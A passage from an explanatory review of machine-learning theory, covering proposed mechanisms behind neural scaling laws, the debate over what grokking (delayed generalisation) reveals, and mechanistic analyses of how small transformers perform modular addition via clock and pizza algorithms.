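Even an exact match would not show that skills are discrete, because gradual learning can lead to the same formulas. The Geometry model provides an example. Under ordinary gradient descent with perpendicular directions, the unlearned part of each skill shrinks as e^(−2pᵢt), in suitable units of time. Every skill starts improving at once and none of them jumps. The total loss is then

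L = Σ pᵢe^(−4pᵢt)

At time t, the network has almost finished learning skills with frequencies well above 1/t and has hardly started on those with frequencies well below 1/t. If the nth most frequent skill has frequency proportional to n^(−a), the boundary between the two groups lies near n = t^(1/a), and the remaining loss is proportional to t^(−(a−1)/a). The Quantization Model has the same exponent for loss as a function of training steps.

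Other derivations do not involve a list of skills. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) starts from the limited space inside a language model. A model may need to represent more than 50,000 tokens with at most a few thousand dimensions, so it has to use overlapping directions (superposition). For random directions in m dimensions, the average squared overlap is 1/m, so doubling the network's width halves the interference between tokens.

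In the toy model with strong superposition, the loss fell in proportion to 1/m, where m is the model's width, for a wide range of feature frequencies. Fits to the losses of four families of language models gave a width exponent of 0.91, close to the predicted 1. In the Chinchilla models, the number of parameters grows roughly as the width to the power 2.52, so the prediction corresponds to a parameter exponent of about 0.40. The measured value is about 0.35.

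All three of these researchers had also worked on *Physics of Skill Learning*, so largely the same people produced two explanations of a similar exponent within a few months. The exponent cannot show whether a small network has a higher loss because it lacks some skills completely, as in the Quantization Model, or because it represents everything but with more interference, as under strong superposition.

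Liu, Liu and Gore also measured the average squared overlap in the language models' output layer and found that it did fall roughly as 1/m. This is better evidence than the exponent, since it concerns a quantity that should matter if their theory is right. However, the review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) argues that the result supports a particular view of the output layer but doesn't show why the whole network's loss falls. It recommends testing whether interference predicts how the loss responds to changes in width or in the data.

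*Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) explains the data exponent by how far back in a text a network can usefully look. The correlation between tokens n positions apart falls as n^(−β), while the sampling noise in a dataset of P tokens is about P^(−1/2). The network can therefore detect correlations only up to a distance of about P^(1/(2β)). If uncertainty about the next token, given the previous n tokens, falls towards its floor as n^(−γ), the loss above that floor is proportional to P^(−γ/(2β)).

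The formula used estimates of γ and β for a collection of children's stories and for Wikipedia articles, and it closely matched the slopes for transformers trained on each. No parameter was adjusted to fit those slopes. However, counting every long context is impractical, so γ was estimated from networks' losses, and the prediction is not completely independent of trained networks. The theory also assumes that networks quickly learn to use the context within their reach, but not that they learn anything in discrete steps.

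### Looking for jumps beneath the average

A more direct approach is to break the loss into parts and look for jumps. Separating the loss by token may not be enough, because one token can depend on several skills. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, also separated the loss by direction in parameter space. They chose the directions in which the loss curved most. For each short movement along a direction, they estimated the change in loss as the slope times the distance moved, plus a correction for curvature. They then grouped tokens whose losses changed at similar times.

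Their first network was a small transformer that learned to add three-digit numbers. Groups based on ordinary loss curves separated the digit positions but did not isolate carrying, the skill of adding a 1 from the previous column. In the best of these groups, 51 per cent of the tokens involved a carry, compared with 97 per cent in the best group from the new method. After step 1,000, when the average loss had levelled off, 35.5 per cent of the new groups had a breakthrough, while none of the groups based on ordinary loss did.

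The carrying result shows that an average can hide a recognisable skill, but the breakthrough count is weaker evidence of sudden learning. Kangaslahti and colleagues placed each breakthrough where a curve bends most. Even a gentle curve has such a point, so the count measures how late the groups changed more than how abruptly. The count also depends on the choice of directions. With random directions, the best group still reached 90 per cent for carrying, but the share of groups with late breakthroughs fell to 3.1 per cent.

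They repeated the analysis on a transformer with 40 million parameters trained on English Wikipedia. In 22 of the 26 directions they kept, at least one group had a simple grammatical description, and some groups changed sharply while their ordinary loss curves stayed smooth. One group involved predicting "to" or "from" after the first clause of a sentence. Matching a group to a grammatical label does not show that the direction produces the skill. A researcher could test that by reversing the network's movement along the direction and checking whether the network loses that skill and keeps the others.

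### Rebuilding a network from discrete units

*Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat, September 2026) extends the Quantization Model to skills that build on one another. In this version, the time to learn a unit depends on how often the unit is useful and how hard it is to learn given what the network has already learned.

In the first experiment, a network was trained on 64 odd-or-even tasks that appeared with different frequencies. Each task's loss dropped sharply, but the average loss took 22.6 times as long to fall as the median task's loss. The network generally learned more common tasks earlier, with a rank correlation of −0.80 between frequency and learning time.

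For skills that combine, the theory also predicts the height of a plateau. Minniti and colleagues gave a network tasks whose answer was 0 if two hidden values were both 1, and 1 otherwise. If the network has learned only one of the values, that value settles the answer when it is 0, which is half the time. When it is 1, the answer is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the average loss should be half a bit. In the example they highlight, the loss paused near half a bit before falling again. This is a stricter test than fitting an S-shaped curve, because the theory fixes the height in advance. Even so, they point out that the result does not show that the network computes the two values separately inside.

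The group also tested the scaling laws by choosing the frequencies in the data and comparing the measured exponents with the predicted ones. For scaling with parameters, the three measured exponents were within 6 per cent of the predictions. For scaling with data, the exponent depended heavily on which part of the curve they fitted. In one run with a predicted exponent of 0.25, fitting the full curve gave 0.29, but fitting the first half gave 0.43 and the second half 0.12. They conclude that a scaling curve alone cannot establish the mechanism.

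Minniti and colleagues' last experiment used an ordinary transformer that learned to convert numerals such as 346 into English words. They used its checkpoints to look for sets of predictions that benefited from the same updates at the same stages of training. They required each unit to be either relevant or irrelevant to a prediction, and found 13 units. They then built a smaller network, which they call a Q-model, from these units and trained it to imitate the transformer throughout its training.

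The Q-model had about a third as many parameters as the transformer and chose the same next word 84.7 per cent of the time. But small disagreements added up over a whole number. The transformer wrote 70.3 per cent of unseen numbers entirely correctly, compared with 45.7 per cent for the Q-model.

The team also compared discrete units with the same number of components that could vary in strength and take negative values. In each of the three layers, the discrete units explained between 45 and 53 per cent of the variation in how much the updates helped each prediction, while the more flexible components explained between 75 and 79 per cent. Some of that gap arises because the discrete units can't take negative values, but the comparison gives no sign that the transformer's learning divides naturally into on-or-off units.

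The decomposition did help locate a weakness. The units responded weakly to zeros inside a number, as in 3002, and the transformer made its largest errors on such numbers. Minniti and colleagues then wrote a program for naming numbers, built a second Q-model from its steps, and used that model to guide a new transformer's training. The proportion of numbers written correctly rose from 84.9 to 94.7 per cent. Teaching a network in separate steps can therefore help, but this does not show that the first transformer learned that way without guidance.

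Testing that would require interventions on the first transformer. When Minniti and colleagues deleted the connections between units in the first Q-model, its accuracy fell by 8 percentage points, so those connections matter in the Q-model's imitation of the transformer. The researchers leave open whether interventions on the Q-model correspond to mechanisms in the transformer.

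## Does delayed generalisation show a switch from memorising to understanding?

Researchers use the models of skill learning to look for sudden changes beneath a smooth curve. In grokking, by contrast, the curve itself appears to jump, but this may not reflect a sudden change inside the network.

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) named the phenomenon after a slang word for understanding something deeply. They trained small transformers to complete tables for operations such as addition and division modulo 97, where results wrap round to 0 after 96. They represented each number with an arbitrary symbol, so a network could learn about a number only from the equations it appeared in. In their best-known run, a network trained on half of the division table got nearly all of those equations right within 1,000 steps. It showed very little sign of generalising to the other half until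 step 100,000, and it needed almost a million steps to do as well on that half.

Delayed generalisation suggests that the network first memorised the answers and later learned the rule. Some of the other results fit this explanation, including a two-dimensional map of the output weights in which, for some networks trained on modular addition, the numbers lay in a circle, as on a clock face. But a map of the weights after training doesn't show when the circle formed or whether the network uses it.

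Plots of grokking also usually exaggerate how sudden it is, because they put training time on a logarithmic axis. The steps from 100,000 to a million made up nine tenths of the division run, but on a logarithmic axis they take up no more space than the steps from 100 to 1,000.

### The same curve from a linear model

Levi, Beck and Bar Sinai (2023) produced a similar accuracy curve in *Grokking in Linear Estimators*, using a model with no parts to switch between. The model, called the "student", multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. A "teacher" of the same form, with fixed weights, supplies the correct answers. The inputs are random numbers from a normal distribution, and gradient descent moves the student's weights towards the teacher's.

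The delay comes from the covariance of the training inputs, which describes how much they vary in each direction. Across all possible inputs, every direction varies equally, with a variance of 1. In a limited training set, some directions vary much less by chance. If ν is the variance of the training inputs in one direction, an error in the student's weights along that direction shrinks as e^(−2ηνt), where η is the learning rate. Averaging over directions gives approximately

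L_train = average of ν·e^(−4ηνt)

L_test = average of e^(−4ηνt)

The model is slow to learn directions with a small ν. Errors in these directions hardly affect the training loss, which weights them by ν, but they count fully in the test loss. With 1,000 weights and about 1,110 training examples, ν ranges from about 0.0026 to 3.8, so an error in the slowest direction counts about 380 times as much in testing as in training. The test loss therefore lags behind the training loss, although both fall smoothly.

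The sharp rise appears when the researcher converts loss into accuracy. The student's answers are continuous numbers and never exactly right, so Levi and colleagues counted an answer as correct if its squared error was below a tolerance, ε. Since the errors follow a normal distribution with variance L, the accuracy is

A = erf(√(ε / 2L))

where erf is the error function, which gives the share of a normal distribution that lies within a certain distance of its centre. With ε = 0.001, an answer must be within about 0.03 of the correct one, and the formula gives these values:

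| Loss (L) | Accuracy (A) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% |
| 0.1 | 8% |
| 0.01 | 25% |
| 0.001 | 68% |
| 0.0001 | 99.8% |

The loss falls by a factor of ten from each row to the next. The first two reductions add 22 percentage points to the accuracy, and the next two add 75. Nothing special happens to the student's weights at a loss of 0.001. If the researcher sets ε to 0.1 instead, the same rise occurs at losses a hundred times higher in the same training run.

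Accuracy reaches 95 per cent when the loss is ε/4. With the numbers of weights and examples above and a learning rate of 0.01, the paper's formulas give 95 per cent training accuracy after about 2,400 steps, when test accuracy is still about 17 per cent. Test accuracy reaches 95 per cent after about 23,000 steps. The formulas closely matched simulations without any fitted parameters.

The student computes the same kind of function throughout this run, with weights that get steadily closer to the teacher's. The early part of the run is not memorising, because the student has fewer weights than training examples and so could not store an arbitrary set of answers. An accuracy curve with a long delay and a steep rise therefore does not by itself establish a switch from one way of solving the task to another.

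The choice of tolerance matters in nonlinear networks too. *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues, 2023) plotted the accuracy of one such network at several tolerances. The run appeared to grok at some tolerances but not others, while its training and test losses stayed close together throughout.

### When the test loss also falls late

The threshold explanation does not explain the delay in Power and colleagues' division run. Their network chose among 97 symbols and was correct when the right symbol got the highest score, so the researchers had no tolerance to adjust. More importantly, the delay was visible in the test loss, which rose from about step 100 to about step 100,000 before it fell.

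The linear student cannot behave like this. Its equations imply that

dL_test/dt = −4η·L_train

and since the training loss is never negative, the test loss can never rise. In the 2024 version of their paper, Levi and colleagues accept that their mechanism is "clearly not a general theory of grokking", because it lacks both the rise in loss and the special weight structures that other researchers have found in networks trained on modular arithmetic.

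A late fall in test loss rules out a pure threshold artefact, but it does not require a switch to understanding. *To Grok Grokking* (Xu, Vardi and Safran, 2026) proves that test loss can fall late in ridge regression, which is linear regression with weight decay (shrinking every weight slightly at each step). The training loss falls early, but the test loss stays high long afterwards and eventually becomes as small as desired, given enough data, enough weights and a small enough weight decay.

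In the paper's setting, the student has many more weights than training examples, so the examples constrain the weights in some directions and leave the rest free. Gradient descent quickly corrects the constrained directions. The training data provide no gradient in the free directions, so the weights there stay near their random starting values until weight decay shrinks them. Each step multiplies them by 1 − ηγ, where η is the learning rate and γ is the strength of the weight decay, so the delay is proportional to 1/γ when γ is small. With 100 examples, 1,000 weights, η = 1 and γ = 0.0001, the paper's bound implies that the test loss stays above 0.01 for about 12,000 steps. With a tenth of the weight decay, it stays above 0.01 for about 120,000 steps.

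The simplest version of the proof uses a teacher that always outputs 0. The student soon learns to output 0 on the training examples, but its outputs on other inputs stay random until what is left of its random initial weights has decayed. It generalises late because this decay is slow.

For nonlinear networks, Xu and colleagues have experiments but no proof. In small two-layer networks, the delay responded to weight decay, the number of examples and the size of the starting weights much as it did in ridge regression. This does not establish that the networks generalise late for the same reason. Even the two linear models are delayed for different reasons. Levi and colleagues' student learns slowly from directions that are weak in the data and needs no weight decay, while Xu and colleagues' student needs weight decay to deal with directions missing from the data.

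Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found late generalisation in Gaussian processes, which predict the answer for a new example from its similarity to known ones. Training adjusted how similarity was calculated, including how quickly it fell with distance. In one task, the correct answer depended on three of 40 input values, and the other 37 were random noise. Validation accuracy rose well after training accuracy, and did so only when the training objective included a penalty for complexity.

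Miller and colleagues' linear regression example needed a very particular setup: two training points, three misleading extra inputs calculated from the real one, and starting weights of 0.9 on each misleading input but only 0.0005 on the real one. Even then, validation accuracy did not reach 100 per cent in every run. They suggest that grokking may be possible in any model where both error and complexity guide the search for a solution. Their results show that late generalisation can happen without circuits, but are not evidence of whether a transformer that groks contains circuits.

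### Weight norm

Three explanations of grokking each focus on a different quantity inside the network. The first uses the weight norm, the square root of the sum of the squared weights. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) trained networks with the norm fixed at many different values. The training loss was high at small norms and close to zero above a certain norm, so its graph was L-shaped. The test loss was lowest at an intermediate norm and higher on both sides, so its graph was U-shaped.

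A network that starts with a large norm can quickly fit the training data without generalising. Once the training loss is nearly zero, weight decay is the main force left, and it shrinks the norm exponentially. The time taken to get from a starting norm w₀ to the best norm w_c is then

t = ln(w₀/w_c) / γ

Liu and colleagues used this idea to produce grokking where it does not normally occur. They trained a network with unusually large starting weights on 1,000 images of handwritten digits, instead of the usual 60,000. The network fitted the images quickly but generalised much later. In a transformer trained on modular addition, the delay was proportional to 1/γ over about two orders of magnitude, as the formula predicts.

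This agreement is not enough to identify the cause, because ridge regression gives the same relationship. Kumar and colleagues argue that their explanation, in which the network's internal features start to change late, also predicts this relationship.

Interventions on the norm are better evidence. When Liu and colleagues held the transformer's norm at 0.8 times its usual starting value, training and test accuracy rose together and the delay almost disappeared. *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026) reports that clamping the norm at different values changed the time to generalise about 19-fold, compared with about twofold for changes in the learning rate. The norm affected the speed of generalisation but did not act as a hard threshold. This counts against the simplest version of the account, in which a network generalises once its norm has shrunk to the right size.

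Liu and colleagues measured the norm directly, along with the losses at each fixed norm. They assumed that ordinary training follows the path these measurements suggest, and describe the U shape as "empirically common rather than provably universal". The norm is also weak evidence of how a network works, since two networks with the same norm can compute completely different functions. *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) compares networks matched for norm and concludes that the immediate signal before generalisation is a fall in spectral entropy, a measure of how evenly a network's internal representation is spread over different directions.

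### From lazy to rich training

Kumar and colleagues trained a two-layer network on addition modulo 23, using plain gradient descent without weight decay. It generalised late while its weight norm increased. Citing this and similar work, *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) concludes that a falling norm is "neither necessary nor universally diagnostic of grokking".

In their explanation, the network starts in a "lazy" regime, where its weights move so little that its output is almost a linear function of them:

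f(w, x) ≈ f(w₀, x) + ∇f(w₀, x)·(w − w₀)

The gradient ∇f acts as a fixed set of features, and training only changes how the network combines them. These features may fit the training examples but work poorly on new ones. If training continues, the network can enter a "rich" regime, where the features change to suit the task.

Kumar and colleagues built a minimal model in which they could follow this change. The task was to compute half the square of one combination of D inputs. A network with fixed features needs a number of examples proportional to D², while a network that learns features can succeed with a number proportional to D. Between these two amounts of data, the network can generalise only by changing its features, so it generalises late if the features change late.

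The test loss in this model separates exactly into three parts. The first measures whether the weights have the right overall size, the second whether they point in the right directions, and the third how much the network still relies on a linear function of the inputs, which is useless for this task. During training, the linear part grew first and pushed the test loss up. It later shrank as the weights aligned with the right directions, and the test loss fell. The minimal model therefore reproduces the rise and fall that Levi and colleagues' model cannot, and explains it using quantities measured inside the trained network.

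However, that network is itself the minimal model. In larger networks, Kumar and colleagues relied mainly on an intervention, multiplying the network's output by a constant, α. When α is large, tiny changes in the weights are enough to fit the data, so training stays lazy for longer. Raising α lengthened the delay and lowering it removed the delay, both in a network trained on handwritten digits and in a transformer trained on modular addition. Because they kept the starting norm fixed, these results suggest that large starting weights caused grokking in the *Omnigrok* experiments by making training lazier.

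One measurement by Kumar and colleagues does not fit the explanation that delayed generalisation comes from a change from lazy to rich training. When they compared the transformer with its linear approximation, the losses separated quickly, which means the transformer had left the lazy regime long before it generalised. They conclude that the change is "a sufficient but not necessary mechanism". In the transformer, α, a setting linked to lazy training, controls the delay, but the lazy phase that the explanation starts from was brief.

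### Circuit efficiency

In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) give the explanation closest to the original idea of memorising and understanding. They propose that a network contains two kinds of circuit, one that memorises the training examples and one that generalises. The network learns the memorising circuit faster, but the generalising circuit is more efficient, meaning that it produces larger logits (the scores a network gives to possible answers) for the same weight norm. Larger logits for the correct answer lower the training loss, while weight decay adds a penalty for a larger norm. Gradient descent can therefore reduce the sum of the loss and this penalty by strengthening the generalising circuit and weakening the memorising one, even after training accuracy is perfect.

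Their minimal model replaces both circuits with fixed lookup tables. The generalising table gives the correct answer to every example, and the memorising table gives confident wrong answers to the test examples. The output is

w_G × (generalising table) + w_M × (memorising table)

and training changes only the strengths w_G and w_M. Each strength is the product of two numbers, as in system A, so a small starting value makes it grow slowly. The model groks when the generalising table is slower to strengthen but cheaper in norm. If it costs more norm than the other table, it never takes over, and if the two are equally quick to learn, the test loss falls at once.

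This shows that the ingredients are enough to produce the curve. But the generalising table, like the predictor in system B, is complete before training begins, whereas a real network has to build its circuit. Varma and colleagues point out this difference and don't treat the model as a quantitative prediction for real networks.

Varma and colleagues' stronger evidence comes from new predictions. A memorising circuit has to store more as the training set grows, so it should become less efficient, while a generalising circuit already handles the extra examples. There should therefore be a critical dataset size at which the two are equally efficient. If a network that has generalised continues training on a dataset smaller than this, it should go back to memorising, which they call "ungrokking".

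They tested this with transformers that had learned addition modulo 113 perfectly. After further training on a small enough part of the same data, test accuracy fell almost to zero. The change was sharp at a particular dataset size, which did not depend on the strength of the weight decay. The theory had predicted both results, and the data could easily have contradicted either, so this is much better support than a fit to the original curve. They found the same pattern on many other tasks.

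They also looked for "semi-grokking", in which the two circuits end up about equally strong and test accuracy rises late to a middling level. They trained 200 networks, each on between 1,500 and 2,050 of the 12,769 possible sums. At least six ended this way, and many others stayed at a middling accuracy for millions of passes through the data before generalising fully. This is a weaker test, because the theory was also consistent with one circuit dominating completely every time.

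Varma and colleagues measured efficiency in separate memorising and generalising networks, not in a network that was grokking. They trained the memorising networks on random labels, where there is no rule to find, and attributed the whole weight norm to memorisation. They trained the generalising networks on large datasets and kept those in which a known generalising circuit produced nearly all of the output. For a given logit size, memorising required a larger norm as the number of examples grew, while the norm required for generalising stayed the same. But efficiency varied a great deal between random starts, and the most efficient memorising networks were more efficient than some of the generalising ones.

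The efficiency account also depends on weight decay, which Power and colleagues did not use in their million-step division run. Varma and colleagues accept that their explanation is incomplete and suggest that gradient descent may favour efficient circuits even without weight decay, but they did not test this. Kumar and colleagues object that in their examples the generalising solution had a larger norm than the network's earlier, memorising state. Those networks used a different loss function and no weight decay, so the result limits how widely the account applies but does not refute it for networks trained with weight decay.

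The competition itself remains an assumption. Measuring norms and efficiencies in separate networks cannot establish that both circuits exist in the same network and that one grows at the other's expense. For evidence that the generalising circuit grows, Varma and colleagues rely on earlier work by Neel Nanda and colleagues, who identified such a circuit in transformers trained on modular addition and followed it through training.

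## What was found inside networks trained on modular addition?

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out from the weights how a small transformer adds two numbers modulo 113. The transformer had one layer, with four attention heads followed by a multilayer perceptron (MLP) of 512 neurons. It trained on 30 per cent of the possible sums, fitted them quickly, and generalised after about 10,000 steps.

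### The clock algorithm

On a clock face, three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. In angles, 300° plus 90° is 390°, which points in the same direction as 30°. The transformer adds in the same way, on a circle with 113 positions:

1. The embedding, a table that turns each input symbol into a list of activations, places the number a at the angle wₖa by storing cos(wₖa) and sin(wₖa). Here wₖ = 2πk/113, and the frequency k is the number of times that the numbers from 0 to 112 wind round the circle.
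2. The attention heads and the MLP combine these values into the cosine and sine of the total angle. For the cosine, the rule is cos(wₖ(a + b)) = cos(wₖa)cos(wₖb) − sin(wₖa)sin(wₖb).
3. The output weights give each possible answer c the logit cos(wₖ(a + b − c)), which is largest when c is correct.

The network does this at several frequencies and adds up the logits, because with a single frequency some wrong answers score almost as high as the right one. At k = 14, a wrong answer 8 places from the right one gets 0.998, and the right one gets 1. The network uses the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five have equal weight, the same wrong answer gets about 1.4 and the right one gets 5.

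### Evidence from the finished network

A Fourier transform rewrites a list of numbers as a sum of waves. When Nanda and colleagues applied one to the embedding, they found substantial waves at only six of the 56 possible frequencies, and the later parts of the network used five of those. The weights from the neurons to the logits consisted almost entirely of ten directions, one sine and one cosine for each of the five frequencies.

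The activations followed the same pattern. Along each of the ten directions, the cosine or sine of wₖ(a + b) explained at least 93 per cent of the variation in the neurons' combined activity. The clock formula explained 95 per cent of the variation in the logits.

The team used ablation to test whether the network used the regular waves in its weights or whether they were only a by-product. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits raised the loss significantly. Removing everything except those frequencies lowered it by 70 per cent, which suggests that the rest was mostly noise. When the team deleted the ten directions from the neurons' activations, the loss rose to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 from giving every answer the same probability.

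Four more networks, trained from different random starts, used the same algorithm, each with a different set of three or four frequencies. The researchers found the proposed variables inside the network, and removing them had the predicted effects. These results are good evidence for both of the stronger claims in the opening section, for finished networks of this kind.

### Restricted and excluded loss

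To see when the circuit formed, Nanda and colleagues repeated two of their ablations on checkpoints from earlier in training. To compute restricted loss, they kept only the logit components that the clock algorithm produces at the five key frequencies, plus a constant. A fall in restricted loss means the circuit is getting better at the task, even if the rest of the network masks the improvement. To compute excluded loss, they removed the key frequencies and measured the loss on the training examples. Removing them should do little harm while the network relies on memorisation, because memorised answers should be spread over many frequencies.

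The two measures split the run into three phases. Up to step 1,400, the training loss and the excluded loss both fell while the restricted loss stayed high, as expected if the network was memorising. From step 1,400 to about 9,400, the ordinary training and test losses hardly moved, but the restricted loss began to fall and the excluded loss rose. The network was therefore coming to depend on the clock circuit even for examples it had already memorised. The test loss dropped suddenly only in the third phase, between steps 9,400 and 14,000, when the sum of the squared weights also fell sharply. Nanda and colleagues call this phase "cleanup" because they think weight decay was removing the memorised answers, which had been interfering with a circuit that already worked.

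These measurements support the idea that a generalising circuit grows gradually before the visible jump. They are weaker evidence about what causes the jump, because they show only the order of events and count everything outside the key frequencies as memorisation without identifying a memorising circuit.

The measures also depend on hindsight. Barez and colleagues note that researchers usually derive such measures from the finished mechanism and then apply them to earlier checkpoints. Nanda and colleagues partly avoided this by excluding each of the 56 frequencies in turn and taking the highest loss. This gave broadly similar curves without using the final frequencies, but a researcher would still need to know that the network works with waves. None of the measures can predict when a network will generalise.

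### A theory that assumes the addition

A theory published the year before does make such predictions. Liu, Kitouni and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding Grokking*, studied a toy network that adds the embeddings of its two inputs and passes the total to a second network, the decoder:

output = Dec(E_a + E_b)

They began with ordinary addition, which does not wrap round. Suppose the numbers run from 0 to 3 and the training set includes 0 + 2 and 1 + 1. Both equal 2, so if the decoder gives different outputs for different embedding totals, E₀ + E₂ must equal 2E₁. This places the embedding of 1 midway between those of 0 and 2. If the training set also includes 1 + 3 and 2 + 2, the embedding of 2 lies midway between those of 1 and 3, and all four are evenly spaced along a line. The unseen sum 0 + 3 then has the same embedding total as 1 + 2, so a decoder that has learned the answer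 to 1 + 2 also gets 0 + 3 right.

Liu and colleagues turned this into an effective theory, a simplified account that leaves out most of the system. They replaced the network's real loss with

ℓ = average of |E_i + E_j − E_m − E_n|² / Σ|E_k|²

where the average covers pairs of training sums with the same answer, i + j = m + n. Under gradient descent on ℓ, each pattern of misplaced embeddings shrinks as e^(−λt), with its own rate λ. Two of the rates are always zero, because shifting or stretching the whole line changes nothing that matters. The third smallest, λ₃, sets the time needed to generalise, which is roughly 1/(λ₃η) steps for a learning rate η. If λ₃ is also zero, the training sums do not fix the line and the network should not generalise fully.

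For the numbers from 0 to 9, the theory predicted a threshold at about 40 per cent of the 55 possible sums, and the toy networks showed a sharp change near that point. The theory also correctly predicted that more data would lead to faster learning, but it did not predict the training times accurately. Liu and colleagues suggest that this may be because it leaves out the decoder.

The theory can predict a threshold from the training set alone, which Nanda's measures cannot do. But it assumes how the network combines its two inputs, which Nanda's team had to discover. Liu and colleagues defend the assumption by citing a theorem that any function that ignores the order of its inputs can be written as Dec(E_a + E_b). The theorem shows that a network could work this way, but not that a trained transformer does. Their evidence from a transformer trained on addition modulo 53 was that its embeddings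 formed a circle at about the time it generalised, but a circle also fits the clock algorithm.

### The pizza algorithm

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found a second algorithm that starts from the same circle. They trained transformers on addition modulo 59, some with ordinary attention and some with constant attention, in which the attention weights are the same for every input. Ordinary attention lets the network multiply information from one input by information from the other, as the clock algorithm requires. With constant attention, the network can only average the two embeddings before they reach the MLP.

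The average is the midpoint between two points on the circle:

cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

All pairs with the same total have midpoints on one line through the centre, so the MLP has to identify that line, much like finding the right slice of a pizza. A midpoint can fall on either side of the centre, so the MLP doubles its angle, which makes the two sides equivalent. Because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t, the doubling requires only absolute values, which ordinary neurons can produce easily.

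For a single frequency, the logits are

clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

Both signals are largest at the correct c, but the pizza signal is weak when a and b are nearly opposite each other on the circle. With k = 1 and inputs 29 places apart, it falls below 3 per cent of its full strength. On a 12-hour clock, 1 + 7 and 2 + 8 have different answers but the same midpoint, the centre, so the algorithm can't distinguish them. Networks reduce this problem by using several circles with different frequencies, because inputs that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another.

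Zhong and colleagues used two measurements to identify the algorithms. Gradient symmetricity compares how the logits respond to small changes in the two embeddings, and it is 1 if they respond identically. Distance irrelevance takes the logits for the correct answers and divides their average spread among pairs with the same difference, a − b, by their overall spread. It is 0 if the difference alone determines the logit. A typical pizza network scores below 0.4 and a typical clock network above it. Their two main examples gave these results:

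| | Constant attention | Ordinary attention |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | Pizza | Clock |
| Gradient symmetricity | 0.99 | 0.33 |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy using only three circles | 91.4% | 100% |

The first measurement also tests the 2022 effective theory's assumption that the network computes Dec(E_a + E_b). Such a network must respond identically to changes in either embedding. The network with constant attention almost does, but the one with ordinary attention does not, so the assumption fails for the clock.

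The theory's geometry is wrong for modular addition, even when the network uses the pizza algorithm. On a 12-hour clock, 1 + 5 and 2 + 4 have the same answer, but the midpoints of the two pairs lie 0.50 and 0.87 of the way from the centre to the edge. The effective loss would count this difference as an error, although the network answers both correctly. Liu and colleagues had recognised this limitation and suggested measuring distance so that all points in one slice count as close together.

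### Width and attention strength

To see what determines which algorithm a network learns, Zhong and colleagues varied the attention rate, which mixes constant attention (a rate of 0) with ordinary attention (a rate of 1). Among one-layer networks with circular embeddings, those with low rates mostly learned the pizza and those with high rates mostly learned the clock. Wider networks needed a higher rate to learn the clock. The team explains this by arguing that extra width makes the linear layers more capable but helps attention less. Some networks seemed to be hybrids, with certain circles working as clocks and others as pizzas.

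Every network in this comparison answered all the validation examples correctly, so two networks trained on the same data can reach the same accuracy while combining their inputs differently. The full set of logits can show the difference.

Networks can also learn algorithms other than the clock and the pizza. Only 34 per cent of the successful one-layer networks had circular embeddings, and the share was between 6 and 12 per cent for networks with two to four layers. In some of the others, the embeddings formed lines or looping three-dimensional curves. Zhong and colleagues left analysing those algorithms to future work, so their map of where the clock and the pizza appear describes a minority of the networks they trained.

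### How the MLP doubles the angle

Zhong's team established that the MLP doubles the angle by checking its output for every input, without explaining how the neurons do it. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, found that the neurons jointly approximate an integral, the area under a curve. Each neuron responds mainly to one frequency. If φ is the angle by which its input wave is shifted, its output wave is shifted by about 2φ. In a network with infinitely many neurons and evenly spread shifts, the sum over neurons would become

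∫ ReLU[cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)] · cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(w(a + b − c))

with φ running over a full circle. ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0. In a real network, each neuron supplies one rectangle under the curve. Its shift determines where the rectangle goes, and the sizes of its weights determine the width.

In the main network, the rectangles came within 3 to 5 per cent of the exact integral. As a stricter test, Yip and colleagues used the explanation to prove an upper limit on the error from the weights alone, without trying every pair of inputs. The limits ranged from 48 to 70 per cent, depending on the frequency. These are loose, but without insight into the MLP, no limit could have been proved with so little computation.

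The explanation applies to most but not all networks of this kind. In 100 of 151 networks, each neuron had the same main frequency in its input weights as in its output weights. Those 100 networks used 358 frequencies in total, and for 295 of those frequencies, all the measured errors were below 10 per cent.

The clock formula explained 98 per cent of the variation in the network's complete logits and the pizza formula only 86 per cent, even though the network had constant attention and so could not run the clock algorithm. Choosing between the algorithms by fitting formulas to the complete logits would therefore have given the wrong one. Yip and colleagues traced the clock formula's better fit to a weaker second wave in most neurons, at twice the main frequency. Its contribution is proportional to −cos(w(a − b)) · cos(w(a + b − c)), so it supports the correct answer when the inputs are opposite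 and the main signal disappears. If the second wave has half the weight of the first, for example, the strength of the combined signal varies only between 0.5 and 0.75, instead of between 0 and 1.

### How the waves form during training

These findings describe finished networks. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) offer a theory of how the waves arise during training. They studied a simpler network without attention, which adds the two inputs' embeddings and passes them through one layer of 512 neurons, so the effective theory's additive assumption holds by design. After the network was trained on all the sums modulo 23, each neuron had settled on one frequency, with an output shift twice its input shift. Together the neurons covered all 11 frequencies, with the shifts spread evenly round the circle.

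For an idealised network of this kind, whose neurons square their inputs, He and colleagues prove that the logits are proportional to

−1 + (p/2)·[c = a + b] + (p/4)·([c = 2a] + [c = 2b])

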